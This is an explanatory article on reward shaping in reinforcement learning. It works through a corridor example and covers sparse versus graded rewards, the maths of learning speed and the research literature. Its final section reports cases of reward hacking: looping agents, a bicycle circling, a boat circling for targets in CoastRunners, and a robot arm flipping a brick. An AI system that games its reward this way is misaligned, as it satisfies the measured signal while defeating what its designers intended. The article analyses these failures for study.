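# Graded rewards in reinforcement learning: how reward shaping guides an agent toward a target, and where it misleads

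## What are sparse, dense and graded rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Nobody shows the program the right moves, so it tries different actions and shifts toward those that brought more reward. Wiewiora (2017) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or a loss in a game or profit in finance. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to this signal during training, usually for getting closer to a goal, so that the program has something to learn from before it first succeeds.

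### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position on a board or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns one number, the *reward*. Many tasks consist of *episodes*, which are separate attempts such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. The environment resets after each episode.

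A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode and not just the next one. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Only the next reward matters when γ is 0, but when γ is close to 1, a reward a hundred steps away still matters considerably. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return.

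A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state onward under its policy. A state's reward and value can differ greatly, because a state with no reward may lead directly to one with a large reward. Many algorithms work mainly by estimating values from experience. The agent also starts with no information about the effects or rewards of its actions, so it needs *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

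### A corridor with a goal four steps away

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 4. Its two actions, left and right, each move it one cell, except that going left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of 0.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent that first bumps into the left-hand wall needs five steps, so its return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. The direct route is better only because of the discount. With γ = 1, both agents would get 10, and any policy certain to reach the goal eventually would be optimal, however long it took.

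Under the optimal policy (again with γ = 0.9), the values of cells 0 to 3 are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. They rise toward the goal even though no action in the first three cells earns a reward. An untrained agent doesn't have these values and would have to learn them from episodes in which it happened to reach cell 4.

### Frequency, size and purpose

Rewards differ in how often they arrive, whether their size tracks progress, and whether they define the task or only help with training. People often use "dense reward" to mean informative feedback at every step, without distinguishing these properties. Different rewards for the corridor show how the properties can vary separately.

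| Reward in the corridor | How often it arrives | Does its size track progress? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Sparse | Only at the goal | The task |
| 1 at every step | Dense | No | Neither; it has nothing to do with the goal |
| −1 at every step until the goal | Dense | No | The task, if the designer wants speed |
| Minus the distance to the goal, on arriving in each cell | Dense | Yes | Help with training |
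| 1 on first reaching cell 2 | Sparse | At one point only | Help with training |

A *sparse* reward stays at zero or another constant value almost everywhere and changes only at success or failure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes sparsity from two properties that often accompany it. A reward is delayed if it arrives long after the actions responsible for it, and coarse if it scores a whole sequence without showing which steps were good. A robot arm that earns a reward only after reaching for an object, grasping it and putting it in place faces all three problems. An agent in the corridor faces them on a tiny scale, since it gets one number at the end for four moves.

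A *dense* reward arrives at most or all steps, but its size need not mean anything. The reward of 1 at every step is dense but flat, since cell 1 and cell 3 give the same reward. CartPole, a test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, also has a flat standard reward. The agent receives 1 for each step the pole stays up, whether it is vertical or about to topple. A constant reward also fits the definition of a sparse one, because it changes only when the episode ends. This overlap causes little confusion as long as "dense" refers only to when rewards arrive. An agent can still learn from a flat reward when episodes differ in length, because the *return* then measures how long each episode lasted.

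A *graded* reward is one whose value rises as the agent gets closer to the target. For example, a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal gives −3 on arriving in cell 1, −2 in cell 2 and −1 in cell 3. The reward for first reaching cell 2 also marks progress, but more crudely, because an agent that has not reached that cell learns nothing from it.

Knowing that a reward is dense doesn't tell a designer whether maximising it would be good, because the numbers don't show the reward's purpose. In chess, the *task reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Points for capturing pieces would arrive more often and would roughly track a player's advantage, but no designer wants captures for their own sake, and an agent can take many pieces and still lose. A controller for a chemical vat might instead be rewarded for the rate at which the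 vat makes a useful product. That reward is dense and its size is informative, but it isn't auxiliary, because production is what the operator wants.

### Two things called a gradient

The word "gradient" has two meanings. One is the slope just described, which is how the reward rises from state to state. In the corridor, a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal has a gradient of 1 per cell, pointing right.

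The other is the *policy gradient*, which has nothing to do with positions in the corridor. A policy usually has adjustable parameters, written θ, which in a neural network may number in the millions. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so as to raise the expected return J(θ). The classic estimator, an algorithm called REINFORCE, in its simplest form runs some episodes with the current policy and averages this quantity over them:

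G × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the sum runs over the actions the agent took in the episode. Each term in the sum is the change to θ that would make that action more likely. The sum is multiplied by the return G, so episodes with high returns change θ more.

The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) in every cell. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, so the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. The direct walk has four steps right, so its derivatives sum to 2, and multiplying by its return of 7.29 gives 14.58. The walk that bumps the wall first has one step left and four right, so its derivatives sum to 1.5, and multiplying by its return of 6.56 gives about 9.84. Both episodes increase θ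 and make "right" more likely, but the direct walk increases it more.

The calculation differentiates the policy but not the reward, which enters only as a number the agent collected. Algorithms built on value functions do not need the reward's slope either. After each step, they move the estimate for the state just left slightly toward the reward plus γ times the estimate for the state just reached, and then favour actions that lead to higher estimates. Engineers can build a simulator and a reward that are both differentiable and pass derivatives through them, but most algorithms only compare the returns, or parts of returns, that they have sampled. This is why a referee's verdict or a yes-or-no test can serve as a reward.

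An agent has to discover the slope of a graded reward by trying actions, so the picture of a ball rolling downhill is somewhat misleading. In cell 2, for example, it has to try a step left and a step right, perhaps in different episodes, find that one gave a reward of −3 and the other −1, and shift its policy toward the step with the higher reward. The slope helps only by giving sampled attempts different rewards, and only in states the agent has visited.

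### The definition of shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave shaping its standard formal statement. They describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor and a reward function R. Shaping leaves all of this alone except the last item, which it replaces by

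R′ = R + F

where F, the *shaping reward*, may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The agent then trains on R′. Any ordinary algorithm will do, as Laud (2004) observes in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, because the altered task is just another task.

In the corridor, F could be the distance to the goal before the step minus the distance after it. This gives 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for bumping the wall. On the direct walk, the agent now receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 11, and the return at γ = 0.9 rises from 7.29 to about 10.73. F is the same for a step right from every cell, so the grading is in the running total. Before discounting, an agent in cell 3 has collected 3 in shaping rewards, whatever route it took. A designer can thus reward progress by position or by change of position.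 An agent that stands still receives a reward for position again at every step, but no reward for change.

The agent trains on R′ = R + F, but the designer still judges the finished policy by R alone, as Bahrpeyma stresses. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this mismatch, because the policy that is best for R′ may not be best for R. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best for R′ is also best for R when F is a potential-based shaping reward. For other choices of F, the designer has no such general guarantee.

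Bahrpeyma reserves "shaping" for this additive case. Methods that replace R with a learned reward, or that keep R and steer the policy directly, may serve the same purpose, but the theorems about R + F do not automatically apply to them.

### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied how reinforcement builds up behaviour since the 1930s, but his apparatus had always delivered the food. According to Peterson's *A day of great illumination* (2004), Skinner first shaped a response by hand in 1943, when he and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), the bird learned to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak, and the term first appeared in print in 1951,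 in Skinner's *Scientific American* article on how to teach animals.

The method is to reward successive approximations. To get a dog to hold its head high, Skinner's article advised, pick a horizontal line on the far wall and reward the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once that happens often, choose a higher line and reward only what clears the new one. *LOOK* magazine sent a writer with a Dalmatian called Agnes to test the claim, and within twenty minutes Skinner had her running up a wall. (Dalmatians jump a great deal anyway, as Peterson points out, so the choice of breed was lucky.)

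Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, distinguish two ways of applying the idea to learning machines. In the first, the designer starts the agent on an easy version of a task and gradually makes it harder, as Selfridge, Sutton and Barto did with pole-balancing in 1985. In the second, the designer leaves the task unchanged and adds intermediate rewards, or "progress indicators". Roboticists adopted both the term and the practice in the 1990s. Maja Matarić published work on reward functions for accelerated learning in 1994. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, stayed close to animal training. Their model used well-timed reinforcement to modify a mobile robot's built-in behaviours, and the robot learned several distinct tasks. Dorigo and Colombetti used the term in the title of their book *Robot Shaping*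 (1998), which proposed a discipline of "behavior engineering" for learning robots.

After Ng, Harada and Russell, the additive sense of shaping became standard in the theory. It differs from Skinner's sense, in which the trainer raises the requirement for a reward as the animal improves. A dog that lifts its head only as far as yesterday's mark gets nothing today, so it has no reason to stop there. In the classical R + F, the shaping reward F stays fixed throughout training, so an agent that has found an early approximation of the target behavior can keep collecting F indefinitely. Some later methods revise F as the agent learns, which partly restores the trainer's practice, but Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantees proved for a fixed F may not hold when F changes.

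## Why is a success-only reward slow to learn from, and what does a graded one add?

An agent with a success-only reward can't tell good actions from bad ones until it first succeeds by accident. In some tasks this takes a few attempts, and in others the expected wait doubles with every extra move the task requires. A graded reward shortens the wait by giving some failed attempts more reward than others.

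### Policy gradients when every attempt fails

For m episodes τ₁ to τₘ, George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards*, a course page, writes the policy-gradient estimator in essentially this form:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ G(τᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

A failed episode has a return of G = 0. If all m episodes in a batch fail, every term in the gradient estimate ĝ is 0, so ĝ is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The next batch is then no more likely to succeed than the last.

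Suppose the corridor agent gets only four moves per episode, with no discounting. With p = 0.5, it reaches cell 4 only by going right four times, which has a probability of 1/16. A batch of ten episodes contains no success about 52% of the time. If the goal is 20 cells away and the agent gets 20 moves, the probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Even a batch of 1,000 episodes gives an update of exactly zero 99.9% of the time.

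The true gradient is positive. With a reward of 10 for success, the expected return is 10pⁿ, and its slope in θ is 10npⁿ(1 − p). At p = 1/2, this slope is 1.25 for n = 4 and about 0.0001 for n = 20. For n = 20, the estimator is right on average only because about one episode in a million gives 100, while the rest give 0.

A penalty for failure doesn't help much. If every failed episode returns −1, each one pushes the policy away from the actions the agent took, and these pushes nearly cancel. Many algorithms first subtract the batch's average return, so if all the returns are equal, the update is exactly zero. This happens in language-model training when every sampled answer to a question is wrong.

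A shaping reward adds 1 for each step closer to the goal and subtracts 1 for each step away. An agent that goes right, right, left, right ends in cell 2. It fails to reach the goal but earns 2 in shaping rewards, and the episode pushes θ toward "right" by 2. Some episodes push θ the wrong way. Going left three times and then right earns 1, so the estimator credits the left moves too. But the shaping reward still pushes θ toward "right" by exactly 1 on average over all sixteen possible sequences.

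The average push from shaping is no more than the 1.25 from the goal reward, so the average hardly matters in a corridor this short. The practical difference is that six of the sixteen sequences now contribute, instead of one. When the goal is 20 cells away, the average push from shaping is still above 1, while the push from the goal reward is almost zero.

### Value spreads backward from the goal

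Q-learning, a common algorithm built on value estimates, has the same difficulty in another form. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. In an environment without randomness, it can simply overwrite the old estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

Suppose all the estimates start at 0. Until the agent reaches the goal, each update computes 0 + 0.9 × 0, so the estimates stay at 0. The first arrival changes only the estimate for going right from cell 3. On the next walk, the agent steps from cell 2 into a cell that now has a positive estimate, so the estimate for going right from cell 2 becomes positive too. Later walks extend this back to the start.

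| After direct walk | Right from cell 0 | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The backward spread therefore takes about as many successful walks as there are cells, which is usually quick compared with finding the goal in the first place. *NFQ2.0* (2025) found this pattern on CartPole, where learning without shaping was much slower on average but the agent improved quickly once it had seen the goal state. With the distance-based shaping reward, the corridor agent starts learning before it reaches the goal. A single step right from cell 0 raises that action's estimate to 1, while the estimate for going left is still 0.

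### What a wrong move costs

The wait for a first success depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a wrong move sends the agent back to the start, so that it has to make n right moves in a row, with two moves to choose from at each position. Let Eₖ be the average number of random moves it needs to reach position k. It first has to reach position k − 1 and then make one more move. Half the time that move is wrong, and the agent faces the whole of Eₖ again:

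Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₖ, so Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 2

With E₀ = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and, in general, 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes a similar calculation for a chain of N states, where a random episode reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1). It treats the chain as representative of sparse-reward problems and likens it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is notoriously hard to explore.

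If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each advance and nothing for a wrong move, one try is enough to identify the right move at each position, since an unrewarded move leaves only the other one. The agent needs 1.5 tries per position on average, so the number of tries grows in proportion to n. It also has to walk back after each mistake, so the average number of moves is n(n + 5)/4.

| Right moves needed | Random moves, on average | Tries with a reward for each advance | Moves with a reward for each advance |
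|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 30 | 125 |

But the same success-only reward doesn't always mean an exponential wait, because the wait also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the corridor, a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell. If episodes have no time limit, a random agent reaches a goal n cells away after n(n + 1) moves on average, which is 20 moves for four cells and 420 for twenty.

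How quickly an agent finds the goal also depends on how it learns. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studied Q-learning with a reward of −1 for every move and all estimates starting at 0. This reward gives no hint of where the goal is, but trying an action lowers its estimate below 0, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried and searches systematically. In a task with n states, it reaches the goal within a number of moves proportional to n³ at worst, and no algorithm that starts without information has a better worst-case growth rate. The proof assumes that moves are deterministic and that every state can be reached from every other. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) showed that knowing something about the layout in advance reduces the work further.

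The figure of 2.1 million therefore comes from searching at random. It would be much lower if the agent just kept track of what it had already tried, so a fair test of shaping should also include an agent that does this.

### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed a measure called the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one.

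Formally, a task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions. First, looking H steps ahead must be enough to identify the best action in any state that the optimal policy visits, within a chosen probability of error. Second, the best H-step plan must outperform other plans by a margin large enough, relative to the random variation in returns, for the agent to detect it with a practical number of samples.

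The corridor has a reward horizon of 4 under the success-only reward, because an agent in cell 0 has to look four steps ahead to see any reward. The distance-based shaping reward reduces the horizon to 1. With two actions and a horizon of H, an agent has 2ᴴ action sequences to compare from each state. If the goal is 20 steps away, that is about a million sequences without shaping and two with it.

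Laud and DeJong turned this into a bound for an algorithm that tries every H-step plan from a state, chooses the best first action and moves on to the next state. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states on the optimal policy's routes, and doesn't depend on the total number of states. However, the bound also depends on the probability of reaching the least accessible state on those routes during learning, so one necessary state that is hard to reach can still make learning slow.

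Their experiment used ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping function that already worked well and changed only how often the agent received it, delivering the average over the last 1, 5 or 15 actions. The walker took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres with feedback at every action, 2,700 with feedback at every fifth action, 4,500 at every fifteenth and 7,000 with no shaping. Because the task reward was the distance walked, longer walks earned more even without shaping, so the experiment is better evidence about delayed feedback than about success-only rewards. Laud later found the same relationship in a grid world with random transitions.

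### Ruling out parts of the task

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked why practitioners mostly ignored the exploration methods that theorists had designed, which had good worst-case guarantees, and shaped the reward by hand instead. They argue that in the worst case even the best general-purpose method has to visit every state at least once, and there can be far too many states for that. A designer who roughly knows where the goal is can shape the reward so that the agent skips most of them.

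In their analysis, the designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state under the optimal policy, V*(s). The guess may be wrong, but for some known factor β ≥ 1 it must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

so that βṼ is a ceiling on the true value. A uselessly high guess also meets this condition. The benefit depends on how close the ceiling is to the truth.

They built the guess into UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ and caps value estimates at the ceiling. If an action leads to states whose ceiling is so low that the action can't be the best one, the algorithm stops choosing it after a limited number of tries. It then also stops visiting any state the agent can reach only through such actions.

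The bound is on *regret*, which is the total shortfall in return, compared with the optimal policy, over T episodes. For episodes of L steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the main term grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

L × β × Ṽₘₐₓ × √(|S′| × |A| × T)

where |A| is the number of actions, Ṽₘₐₓ is the highest guess and |S′| is the number of states that the guess fails to rule out. The corresponding bound without shaping has L² in place of L × β × Ṽₘₐₓ and counts every state. It follows that the number of episodes needed to bring the average shortfall down to a given level is proportional to |S′|. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a guess that eliminates the wrong half roughly halves the training. This is much less dramatic than going from two million moves to 125, because the unshaped algorithm in this comparison already explores systematically.

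Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on small mazes with a reward only at the goal. The algorithm learned faster than plain UCBVI, especially in a double corridor with many irrelevant states on one side. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Only very poor guesses did much harm in an open grid, but poor guesses slowed learning significantly in the corridors, which had few routes to the goal.

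These results support shaping as a way to convey prior knowledge, but they don't cover the usual practice of adding F to the reward and running a standard algorithm, because here the guess enters through the exploration bonus and the ceiling. The guesses in the experiments were also distorted versions of the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't have for a new task.

### Newer results on learning speed

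In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Littman and colleagues (2022) recommend rewards that maximise the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives, and that reduce how far ahead the agent needs to look. With γ = 0.9 and a goal 20 cells away, the success-only reward makes going right from the start worth only 0.135 more than bumping the wall. The distance-based shaping reward widens this gap to about 1.01, which is much easier to detect in noisy estimates.

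The gap also appears in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), which derives a regret bound for shaping based on recorded data. One part of the bound is inversely proportional to the gap between each action and the best one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that whether an agent can use a shaping reward to guide its exploration depends on its initial Q-values and the task reward, so the same shaping function can help one agent more than another.

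How a graded reward speeds up learning is well understood in simple cases, but this doesn't prove that it does so in general. For a neural network on a complicated task, the evidence that shaping helps is mainly experimental.

### Other sources of a learning signal

A designer who can't write a good graded reward can instead use a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. A common version is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to state s, so the bonus fades as the state becomes familiar. It requires no knowledge of the goal, but it encourages the agent to explore every unfamiliar state, including those that don't lead toward the goal. Bonuses for unpredictability also suffer from the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent keeps watching a source of random images indefinitely.

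Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared novelty bonuses with shaping rewards that the agent learns for itself from the task reward. The theoretical test case is a chain with n₁ states to the right of the start, n₂ to the left and a reward only at the right-hand end. For a simplified learner, Devidze proved that:

- training without any extra reward takes at least 2^(n₁−1) steps on average
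- learned shaping alone has the same lower bound, because there is no success to learn from
- a novelty bonus reduces the cost to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps
- the bonus and learned shaping together need at most n₁ + n₂ + 2

For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, these come to 524,288 steps for the first two, 1,240 for the bonus and 62 for the combination. A wrong move on this chain sets the agent back only one state, and an agent that picked a direction at random at every step would collect the reward after about 1,300 moves on average. The exponential number of steps therefore comes from the simplified learner as well as from the reward. In experiments with standard algorithms, the combination also beat either component alone.

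Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, trained one agent to propose dense rewards to another. They tested this on ten control tasks, such as getting a humanoid robot to stand up, that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The proposed rewards are random at first and contain no information about the task, but they change the policy in varied directions, which makes an accidental success more likely. Later proposals can build on these successes. The researchers report that this worked better than six other methods, including a novelty bonus, though they have no proof that the two agents converge.

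Relabelling, a technique called hindsight experience replay, lets the agent learn from failures. If an agent aiming for cell 4 ends up in cell 2, the training program can store the episode as a successful attempt to reach cell 2. The agent then learns how to reach some goal from nearly every episode, and it can gradually extend this to the goal the designer wants. The technique suits tasks in which the goal is a place or configuration that the agent can take as an input. It helps little when the agent's failures don't resemble any goal worth learning.

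The designer can also make the training environment easier instead of changing the reward. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared this with reward shaping for agents that received 100 for each completed task and never had their environment reset. One of the shaped rewards depended on distance to the goal, and another gave 1 for picking up a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. Agents trained in the easier environment did better on all the test tasks than agents trained with shaped rewards.

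Demonstrations by a person or another program give the agent a better starting point. In the task where mistakes send the agent back to the start, suppose that imitation has already taught it to choose the right move with probability p at each position. The average number of moves before its first success is then

(p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

For n = 20, the expected number of steps is 2,097,150 when p = 0.5 but only about 72 when p = 0.9. The reward is equally sparse in both cases, but the agent finds it much sooner when p = 0.9.

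### When a sparse reward is enough

A success-only reward can thus work well when the untrained agent already succeeds now and then. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers a reason why this happens so often in practice. In many standard test environments, an agent can do well by estimating the return of each action if it acts randomly afterwards, then picking the action with the highest estimate, sometimes after a few steps of lookahead. In the corridor, for example, a step right has a higher expected return than a step left even if the agent moves randomly from then on. The training required grows exponentially only with the amount of lookahead, which is typically much smaller than the length of an episode.

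In such tasks, shaping saves some time but adds a second objective that the designer has to get right. *NFQ2.0* recommends leaving it out when the main aim is to reach the target as quickly as possible, because a simple penalty for each step outside the target area already expresses that aim. However, the agent then has to find the target without the shaping reward's help.

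## How can a graded reward change what the best behaviour is?

A graded reward changes the best behaviour when an agent can earn more by collecting intermediate rewards than by finishing the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happens in the corridor if the designer changes the reward for a step away from the goal from −1 to 0 and keeps the reward of 1 for a step toward it.

An agent that walks straight to the goal then collects 1, 1, 1 and 11, for a return of about 13.6. An agent that steps right, left, right, left forever collects 1 on every other move:

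1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The optimal policy does slightly better, earning about 51.2 by walking to cell 3 and then going back and forth between cells 2 and 3. It never takes the last step, so it scores 0 on the task reward alone. This is the best policy for R + F, so the learning algorithm isn't at fault.

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns high training reward without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020), which lists badly designed shaping as one cause. Shaping can go wrong in several ways, and some of the best-known cases show more than one.

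### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

The corridor agent can earn the same bonus any number of times, because going back carries no penalty. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a larger version of this problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent started in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. The discount factor was again 0.99. Over 100 episodes, the agent got worse at the task because it gradually discovered that it could go round in a loop, and it did worse than an agent without a bonus.

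The bonus in this experiment depended only on the action. If walls work as they do in the corridor, an agent could even keep pushing against the right-hand edge and collect 1 at every step. That would total 100, twice as much as stepping back and forth.

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed the grid as a simplified copy of an older case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. The target was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the target but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm pointed out that the reward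 function favoured this behaviour, and that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is very stable.

A rough calculation shows why circling could earn so much reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gains on the target, with no discounting. On a circle of radius r, it gains about 2r metres during one half of each lap and isn't penalised for moving away during the other half. A lap is 2πr metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, whatever the radius, compared with 1 for riding straight at the target. But the straight ride ends after 1,000 metres, while the circling bicycle can keep going. After about 3.1 kilometres, it has earned as much shaping reward as it would have from the whole straight ride.

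The soccer robot is nearly as well known, although there is less evidence for it. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a forum post that retells the story, notes that it comes from a personal communication to Stuart Russell. The post doesn't give the size of the rewards or the length of training, so although the story is a useful illustration of a repeatable bonus, a designer can't use it to judge how large a bonus is too large.

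*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Even so, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could achieve by completing the course normally.

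Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is reasonable if the real task is to finish the race. But OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, whereas in the bicycle example the designers added a hint to a reward for the real task. The score didn't directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. CoastRunners is therefore an example of both a repeatable bonus and a poor proxy for the goal.

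### Hints worth more than the task

A bonus can also change the best behaviour when the agent can't collect it in a loop. Suppose a chess agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a designer adds the usual points for captures (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen). The agent can capture each piece only once. But a knight is worth 3 points and the difference between winning and losing is only 2, so the agent should give up a won game if that lets it take an extra knight.

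The designer can limit this effect by giving a smaller reward for each point. The opponent's pieces are worth 39 points, ignoring promoted pawns, so at 0.025 per point the captures in a whole game add up to less than 1. No number of captures can then make up for turning a certain win into a draw. But if taking an extra pawn turns a win into a loss one time in a hundred, the best policy for the combined reward would still take it, because the capture adds 0.025 and lowers the expected task reward by only 0.02.

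Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, attributes the soccer robot's behaviour to the accumulated reward for touching the ball, which eclipsed the reward for scoring. This fits the description of the bonus as repeatable, since a single touch may be worth far less than a goal, but the robot can touch the ball thousands of times. The most the agent can collect in an episode matters more than the size of one bonus, and that total may be very large when the bonus is repeatable.

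### Rewards that stop when the task is done

Some shaping schemes reward the agent at every step, based on where it is. An agent that finishes the task then gives up all the rewards it could have earned by staying nearby.

Suppose the corridor agent receives a reward equal to the cell's number each time it arrives in one of cells 1 to 4, plus the 10 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, walking directly to the goal has a return of about 19.5, while walking to cell 3 and then alternating between cells 2 and 3 has a return of about 248. The reward rises by 1 with each cell, as a designer would want, but the agent still does better by never finishing.

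Subtracting 4 from each of these shaping rewards makes the reward equal to minus the distance to the goal and leaves the slope unchanged. The agent now receives a negative reward at every step until it finishes, so the direct walk is best again. Adding a constant to every reward would not change the best behaviour in a task that never ended, but here it determines whether the agent should end the episode. Negative rewards can also lead an agent to end an episode early by failing, as in some versions of CartPole.

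Parr describes the bicycle problem as one of this kind, with a bonus for staying balanced. If turning toward the target risks a fall, the agent may do better by riding in safe circles and collecting the bonus. In Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, the reward was for riding toward the target, so Parr's version is better read as a realistic hypothetical example.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) provide a real, though less clear-cut, example in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, in episodes of 150 steps (7.5 seconds). The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so they added intermediate rewards. In the published design, the arm receives 0.125 when its fingers are around the brick, 0.25 when it has lifted the brick and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

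While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because it would stop receiving the reward for grasping before it started receiving the one for stacking. They don't give the reward values that produced this failure, so it isn't certain that holding the brick was the best behaviour. In the published design, the arm receives these rewards at every step. Holding the brick for a whole episode gives at most 37.5, while a stack completed halfway through gives 75 from then on, so an arm that only holds the brick has failed to learn the best policy. If the arm had received the stacking reward only once, four steps of holding would have matched it, and continuing to hold the brick would have been optimal.

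In the experiments with the finished rewards, the arm quickly learned to grasp when it was rewarded for reaching and grasping, but it got no further. It learned the whole task only when the researchers also rewarded it for moving the held brick closer to the other brick.

### Measurements that come apart from the goal

The same arm also learned to flip the brick over. The grasping reward was meant for lifting the brick, but Popov and colleagues had calculated it from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise much more easily by turning the brick upside down than by picking it up.

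The designers meant to reward a grasp but rewarded a height, which is a different kind of error from choosing the wrong bonus size. Height is a good proxy for a grasp only while the brick stays the right way up. As with the refusal to stack, the flip may not have been the best behaviour overall, since a completed stack would have earned more under the published values. But flipping the brick was an easier way to earn the intermediate reward, and it taught the arm nothing useful about stacking.

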